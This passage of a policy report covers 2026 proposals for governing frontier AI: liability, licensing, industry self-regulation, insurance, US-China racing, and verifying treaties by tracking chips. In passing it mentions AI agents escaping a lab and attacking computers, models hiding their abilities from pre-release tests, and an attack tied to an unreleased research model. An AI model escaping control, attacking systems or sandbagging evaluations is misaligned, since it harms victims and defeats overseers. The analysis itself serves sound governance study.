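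If California wins and the court rules that reasonable care includes monitoring agents during dangerous tests, every developer would know that leaving them unmonitored is expensive. Judges would then have created a small common standard, though only after an accident and possibly years of litigation. OpenAI let outsiders investigate an accident, but the suit may make other companies hesitate to do the same if they expect a state to use the results against them.

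Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for all the harm it causes. It may deter too little when the harm is catastrophic, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The safeguard prevents $20 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss without the safeguard is only $2 billion, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*.

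The problem is worse with smaller companies. A developer worth $2 billion that posed the same danger would have an expected loss of $20 million, a hundredth of the larger company's. An attacker looking for the least protected model may therefore find it at a company with little to lose in court. After an attack, victims might also be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. For harm beyond that amount, a rule has to apply before the harm occurs, because a bankrupt company can't pay the full $2 trillion even if a court awards it.

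## Who should set and enforce common standards?

A rule that applies before any harm occurs needs someone to write it, test models against it and act when a model fails. In 2026 the heads of two leading developers each proposed an institution to do this, and two members of Congress proposed banning the most dangerous systems outright. All three plans would eventually go further than the voluntary federal system of June 2026, in which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days early. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models that system covers, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

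### Regulating models like aircraft

Amodei wants the American government to be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models. The Federal Aviation Administration has similar power over airliners: it must certify a design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated R&D that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

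Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is a list of recommended provisions, not a finished bill. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether the report's conclusions are sound.

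These provisions are milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner must be certified before it enters service, but the framework doesn't require a developer to wait for the evaluator's opinion before each release. Giving an agency the power to block a model is only one of several options for lawmakers. Under that option, the agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if either the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, block further releases until the problem was fixed, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. In the most cautious version, the agency would first have to persuade a court.

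The June provisions do not limit training. In November, Anthropic went further and asked for a law that could stop training as well as release.

### A self-regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private, industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and its government supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

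In July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Developers would probably provide most of the money for Hassabis's body, because it would need enough to hire first-rate researchers and run large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether its weights were open or closed and whichever country it came from. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

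At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, though he does not say how.

### One model under both systems

Suppose a developer plans to release a model a month after finishing it. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into several well-defended networks without human help. The developer adds filters, but a skilled attacker can get around them within a day.

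Anthropic's framework covers the company because of its size, so the company has to test the model's hacking ability and publish a summary of the results at release. It releases the model on schedule because it considers its filters adequate. Its last risk report came out in February, so the next is due by August, and the evaluator's full review may not come until then. The evaluator finds that the filters are weak and the risk is significant. This gives the agency grounds to act, and the agency asks a court to restrict the model. If the danger is imminent, the agency may be able to restrict the model first and seek the court's approval afterwards. By August the model has been on sale for four months, which is about as long as open-weight developers have recently needed to catch up.

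If the evaluator had instead approved the filters, an agency with only the narrowest of the suggested powers could not have overruled it, even if the government's own hackers had bypassed the filters.

Hassabis's plan covers the model because of its scores. In early March, the company sends it to the standards body, which tests it with government agencies because hacking affects national security. The testers get past the filters within the month and tell the company. In the voluntary phase, the company can still release the model on 1 April, though doing so would be embarrassing if the finding became public. In the mandatory phase, it can't deploy the model in the United States until the model passes.

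The mature version of the industry body is closer to the FAA than Anthropic's June provisions are, because a model must pass the body's test before release. But moving from the first phase to the second would require a law, or at least some delegated government power, because otherwise the least careful company could decline to take part.

Neither plan would reliably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because testing models before release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of it. Anthropic would at least have to discuss in its risk reports internal models that are substantially riskier than its public ones.

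### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

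The precursors matter more than the ban on superintelligence itself, because a law that applied only once a superintelligent system existed would come too late if the system could escape its makers' control. But a list of early warning signs may also cover useful models that are not very dangerous, and Reason argues that this one would cover models already on sale. The government would also have to decide whether a model had a listed trait, so a ban faces the same measurement problem that makes capability thresholds so hard to agree on.

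A ban does have one clear advantage over the other two plans. American developers would not have to worry that a domestic rival was about to overtake them with a prohibited system, and the government would not have to judge whether that rival's safeguards were good enough.

| | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above set levels of computing and of revenue or spending | Any model above benchmark thresholds | Superintelligent systems and those with precursor traits |
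| Who judges | Independent evaluators, then an agency and possibly a court | The standards body, with federal agencies on national security | The federal government |
| Power to block release | Yes, after specified failures | Only in the mandatory phase | Yes, by outright prohibition |
| Power to slow development | None in June, proposed in November | Could coordinate a slowdown | Pauses advanced development |
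| Who pays | Developers, perhaps through a common fund, with some public money | Mostly developers | Presumably taxpayers |
| Earliest start | Evaluators within six months of a new law | As soon as the companies set it up | After a new law |

### Progress by December 2026

None of the three institutions existed by early December, but Hassabis's idea had come closest. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it within days and that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. The Trump administration considered a version supervised by the SEC. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but its experience is in financial markets.

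A draft executive order to create the body then stalled, reportedly after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and NVIDIA's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, and had not described any power to punish a member. A self-regulatory organisation in the usual sense has a government supervisor,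 so this plan lacks an important part of the FINRA model.

The White House is also pressing ahead with the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

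The bill in Congress closest to Anthropic's framework is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws remain in force.

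*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stricter than Anthropic's framework in at least one respect. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while Anthropic would count it only if it caused death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore probably be reportable under the bill but might not be under the framework.

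The ban has made less progress. In November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, and in early December Sanders again called for a pause and a ban.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any of these laws would therefore need some Republican support, and the FRONTIER Act has an advantage because its sponsors come from both parties.

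### What happened when other industries policed themselves

Other industries have tried self-regulation after disasters, with very different results.

The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's inspection teams, which included staff from other utilities, regularly examined and graded each plant. INPO kept the grades from the public but announced them to the assembled chief executives, so a company with a badly run plant was shamed in front of its peers.

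A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body, probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every operator had joined, so there was no comparison group. In the same years, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running.

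*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's close study of INPO, explains that each operator had a strong interest in how the others behaved because they believed one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. They also had little reason to hide good ideas, since most utilities were regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed without government help. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing report, and the company's top executives left. The shutdown gave the board a reason to listen to criticism that managers had been able to ignore.

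Self-regulation worked less well in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. The association did not penalise members that broke the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 at about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms, adjusting for size and type of business. Members tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and they reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. A heavily polluting firm could apparently join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing very little.

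Firms chose whether to join, so Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that choice in two studies published in 2013. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, whereas its pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers may police one another fairly well on dangers that hurt them directly, such as agents that attack their own systems. They may do worse on dangers such as help with biological weapons, where strangers would suffer most of the harm.

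FINRA's record is mixed, although it has legal powers that the chemical association lacked. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises lawyers in securities cases, had identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

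*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a history of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. FINRA makes these records public, so publicity alone did not keep offenders out of the industry. But the study does not compare FINRA with direct government regulation, which might have done no better.

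The three cases suggest that peer pressure works when members suffer from one another's failures and someone outside the group can punish the worst offenders. AI developers partly meet the first condition. In November four advocacy groups sued five of them together over the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. But the developers compete much harder than the utilities did, and one company's accident could bring its rivals new customers as well as lawsuits.

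The planned Standards Authority lacks the second condition because it has no supervisor and no announced penalties, so it looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. He thinks self-regulators can play a narrow role there but cannot replace public oversight. An industry body could reasonably write and update the tests because it has the expertise, while a government agency decides what happens to a developer that fails them.

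### Insurers as enforcers

A law could instead require every frontier developer to carry insurance against catastrophes. With its own money at stake, the insurer could inspect the developer, charge more for careless work, or refuse cover until the developer fixed a problem. If a developer could not legally operate without cover, a refusal would be as powerful as a regulator's order.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's prevention efforts outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, has collected cases where insurers helped and cases where they didn't. Some enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged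 companies to hide information and comply only superficially.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own jointly. A single insurer would not have to undercut competitors. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a stake in their conduct, as nuclear operators did. The mandate would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then be insuring itself.

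The amount of cover a law requires can decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. In the earlier example, a developer worth $200 billion had no financial reason to buy a $5 billion safeguard against a 1% chance of $2 trillion in harm. If a law made it insure another $300 billion of damage at a fair price, the safeguard would save it $3 billion in premiums as well as $2 billion in its own expected losses. The safeguard would then just pay for itself.

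But $300 billion is a huge sum to insure. The American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which all reactor operators share the cost of one operator's disaster, provides roughly $16 billion. With $16 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the developer only $160 million in premiums, so the developer would still refuse it. An insurer could demand cheaper precautions, such as monitoring agents during dangerous tests, but it would have too little at stake to insist on the most expensive ones.

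Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price for harm that has never happened. Anterola and colleagues, for example, could not estimate the expected harm from AI-assisted biological attacks. Insurance is better suited to cyberattacks and accidents involving AI agents, where insurers can learn from a growing number of real cases.

### Capture, and the burden on smaller developers

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The risk is obvious when three leading developers set up and fund their own standards authority. Li reports that some people in the industry fear the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers who have no part in writing the standards. The standards are not expected to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first, but could apply to them later.

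Anthropic faces a similar accusation over its proposals for laws. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November accuses it of having "lobbied [lawmakers] for self-serving regulation". Parts of the framework would suit the company, such as a channel for reporting rivals that distil Anthropic's models.

The accusation fits other parts less well. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would replace state laws with weaker rules, whereas the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has campaigned for a single national standard. The framework's duties would also fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and hardly any start-ups would meet its revenue or spending thresholds.

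Developers could also capture the evaluators. Anthropic proposes excluding anyone with a financial interest in the developer, having the government assign highly rated evaluators at random in important cases, and perhaps paying them from a common fund. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator. But the Center for AI Safety describes Anthropic's leaders as almost the only funders of AI safety organisations, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. An evaluator with no stake in Anthropic could still hope for a grant from one of its co-founders. A common fund would therefore have to provide enough money for evaluators to do without such grants, and someone other than the developers would have to control it.

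Smaller developers complain instead that fixed costs hurt them more. A $1 million audit would cost a company 0.2% of its revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 10% if it is $10 million. Both plans address this by exempting companies or models below a threshold. But a small company can still be dangerous, so the exemptions leave a gap. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover a small developer with a very capable model, while Anthropic's financial thresholds would not, although the company says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

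Open-weight developers would find common standards the hardest to meet. If a standard requires filters that users cannot remove, no open-weight model with a dangerous capability can pass, so the standard effectively bans publishing the weights of these models. Supporters can reply that a stricter test before release is justified because the government can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but can't recall published weights. That is a good argument for models that really are dangerous. But under such a test, whoever sets the threshold decides how capable an open-weight model may be, which is a strong reason to include open-source developers on the board, as Hassabis suggests.

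### Tests that age, and governments that can't keep up

Hassabis wants to update the tests roughly every quarter. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 1.6-fold in that time and nearly sixfold in a year. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers are covered, and could update its guidance as the technology advances. A threshold written into a statute could easily go unchanged for much longer. But frequent updates give more discretion to whoever makes them, so the body would have to publish its reasons if it wanted rivals to trust the results.

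The American government is poorly prepared to set and enforce common standards. Its testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

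Mandatory testing may achieve little if the agency responsible for it is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory government evaluation before release because the evaluators could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The proposal would therefore restrain developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to meet its deadlines. But the institute notes that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a well-equipped public agency might do the job faster than a new industry of private assessors.

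Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too much on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA used its power to reverse a release only after the second crash, when it grounded the model for 20 months. A regulator of frontier AI would also be tempted to rely on developers, who know their models better than anyone else.

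Hiring people who understand the models is difficult too, because many of them have worked for a developer. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding all such people would limit conflicts of interest but leave the agency with fewer experts.

A government may also misuse the power to block models. The secret decisions behind the Fable 5 shutdown made this fear more plausible, and the Associated Press reports that officials at the testing centre have since been asked to report informally to the White House. Anthropic's framework would limit the danger by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and by giving developers a fast appeal to the courts. An industry body would be more independent of the president, but a court might still require the government to review its most serious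 decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case.

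## What happens if some countries do not take part?

A country's laws can bind all the developers within its borders, but only those. Countries that would all prefer slower progress may therefore race for the same reason companies do, and no government above them can make a rule for everyone. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

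There is a serious argument against the United States slowing down if China does not. The most dangerous models would still appear, but Chinese developers would control them, and the United States would have lost the lead it could have used to bargain for Chinese restraint. A Chinese promise to slow down would not solve the problem, because China might break it in secret. The strength of this argument depends on how long the American lead would last, how much China relies on foreign chips, and whether China wants to avoid some of the same harms.

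### How quickly would the lead disappear?

President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in September that the United States was ahead in AI by "at least a year", and perhaps two (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Tests of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, usually find a gap of only a few months. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

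If the leader slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the gap closes by half a month every month, so a 12-month lead lasts two years and a 4-month lead lasts eight months. If the leader slows by only a fifth, the 12-month lead lasts five years and the 4-month lead lasts 20 months. If the leader halts completely, they last 12 months and 4 months. Bessent's objection is therefore much stronger against a pause than against pacing, and Trump's own estimate of the lead weakens it further.

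The follower may also slow down when the leader does. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal. Li Gan's model of a pause similarly predicted that a country six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped.

The United States has some control over its lead in AI because it can restrict access to chips. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, but few people doubt that a shortage of computing power holds those developers back.

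The controls have gaps, though. Chinese firms were using data centres abroad, so in November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China threatened countermeasures, and that Trump suggested selling China NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

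Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter is harder to test. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to race harder.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model of this race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the more the winner stands to gain, the fewer situations there are in which both countries would rationally agree to slow down. In one outcome, which resembles Bessent's fear, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. The follower stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips doesn't stop it. This is only a model, but it suggests that showing Chinese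 leaders evidence of the danger may do more to bring about an agreement than further chip controls.

### What China says and does

China has been more willing than the United States to call for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, China was calling for a global body open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But China's proposal does not commit China to slowing down, and a body open to all countries would also give it a say over American companies.

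China and the United States have made one modest agreement on AI. At their September summit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both measures appear in the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's list of summit results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same two measures, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

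If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, the American government could use the channel to tell China that the attack was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. The channel would not prevent the escape, and neither government's announcement limits what developers may build.

China has regulated generative AI since 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal model that does AI research. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that China has recently added rules for human-like AI and for the agent OpenClaw.

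In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and said one aim was to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and does not cover access through websites or apps. The controls would give the government more control over which technology leaves China, but would not slow development there or recall models whose weights people have already downloaded.

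These rules show that China can stop a product when it wants to. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a state so ready to suppress potential harms has not slowed AI research. Its leaders may think the danger is remote, or fear an American lead as much as Bessent fears a Chinese one. An offer of mutual restraint would help show which explanation is right, but the United States has not made one, and Trump said in September that it was "not going to be putting on brakes".

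China shares some interests with the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country wants criminals or terrorists to get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that an attack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the world economy. They also cite a test in which a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models. China could close this gap without giving up any military advantage.

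Bessent has also said Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement mentions this agreement. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that, after a meeting in November, Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what those would be.

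### Four possible agreements

The global step of Amodei's plan for pacing contains four possible agreements, which DT Next lists from easiest to hardest:

| Agreement | What each side would have to verify | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | That models refuse to help, and that no secret state programme uses them | A weapon that might also infect its own people |
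| Test models before release | That the model released is the one tested, and that it did not hide its abilities | Earlier sales, or a cyber weapon that its rival knows nothing about |
| Limit the speed of self-improvement | How much AI contributes to building its successors | A lead that may grow with every generation |
| Pace all frontier development | All large-scale computing, and research that makes it more efficient | Possibly a permanent lead |

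The ban on dangerous uses is easy to accept because most countries have already renounced biological weapons, but verifying it would be much harder. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme for almost two decades. The convention still has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001.

But outsiders can at least check whether a public model refuses dangerous requests. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so an effective ban might have to stop developers from publishing some models' weights. China would lose more from such a ban because its developers lead in open-weight models.

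Mutual testing would require countries to share sensitive information. A model that can find flaws in a rival country's software is also a weapon, and the rival could use the test results to prepare its defences. Each country might instead run an agreed test at home and let the other watch. Bessent said the US and China would use talks planned for November to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be easier because neither country would have to hand over a model or believe the other's results.

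**A speed limit** could be a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted 14 days and wants a law requiring 60 to 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Over six generations, a 14-day wait would add 12 weeks in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

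ABC News quotes Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The New Indian Express objects that satellites, which can count missiles, can't measure self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering routine questions. The 1963 nuclear test ban similarly allowed underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

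**Full pacing** asks countries to give up the most, but it may be easier to verify than the speed limit. If an agreement limited the total amount of computing, inspectors would not have to work out what each data centre was doing, and large construction sites and power lines are hard to hide. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes such an agreement, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build.

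Such a cap would slow progress but not stop it. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as they did until 2023, a country with a fixed number of chips could still do the equivalent of 2.8 times as much work each year as the year before.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so a register could record each chip when it leaves the factory and again when it reaches a data centre. Inspectors could then visit the data centre, compare serial numbers with the register, and check whether the electricity use matches the number of chips. These checks need little new technology, but smugglers and undeclared factories could leave gaps in the register.

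Large training runs are hard to conceal today. An NVIDIA H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law applies, would keep 30,000 of these chips busy for a little over three months. The chips and their cooling would use about 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. But if the computing needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, after two years the same result would need fewer than 4,000 chips. An agreement that sets a computing limit would therefore have to lower it regularly.

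Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips had done. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would check that the training described in the log could have produced the saved weights. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run had used 2% of a country's chips, records from 150 chips would have about a 95% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

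Inspections only work if nobody can falsify the records. The country under inspection owns the building and has unlimited time alone with the chips, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant chips like those the SL5 standard calls for. These are not yet on sale. Methods for proving what a training run did also need more work before rival states can rely on them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty that would limit the scale of training and track chips. The treaty's supporters think racing is more dangerous, but they concede that the United States would give up its technological lead and that sensitive information might leak to inspectors. The access inspectors need to rule out cheating may also show them how the best models work.

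Many people at the leading companies agree that the verification tools are not ready. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress wants similar work on verification but also wants to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power. These aims may conflict, because China could see the effort to extend the lead as preparation for winning the race.

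### An agency like the IAEA, or a club of democracies?

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict the use of dangerous systems. By 2026 Altman, like Hassabis, wanted the United States to lead the effort to set common rules.

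The IAEA is an awkward model for AI inspections. It mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept its inspections only voluntarily. In AI, those two countries most need inspecting. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent, because under it American and Soviet inspectors worked at each other's missile plants for years. A US-led agency might persuade allies to accept inspections, but China would be very unlikely to let its main rival run them.

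The leading developers have mostly sought to work with allied countries first. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the offer provided that they and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

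Brookings points to the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. A country that ignores these rules may be blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with it. A club of rich countries can therefore put pressure on outsiders. A similar club for AI could deny careless developers access to chips, cloud services and customers. This might work well against a company that wants to sell abroad, but poorly against a military laboratory or a model that anyone can download.

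Ryan (2026) objects more broadly, in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, and a coalition of trusted partners leaves out some of the most important ones. Countries are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly worries that limits agreed by a few companies in one country could concentrate power further (quoted in DT Next).

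A coalition without China can't reliably contain a dangerous capability, but an agreement to limit the pace of development doesn't need every country. Very few countries can train frontier models or make the chips needed to train them, so the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could set such a limit together. Most other countries could not break it even if they refused to sign. A ban on dangerous uses would need many more members, because anyone with a downloaded model could break it.

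### What national rules are worth without an agreement

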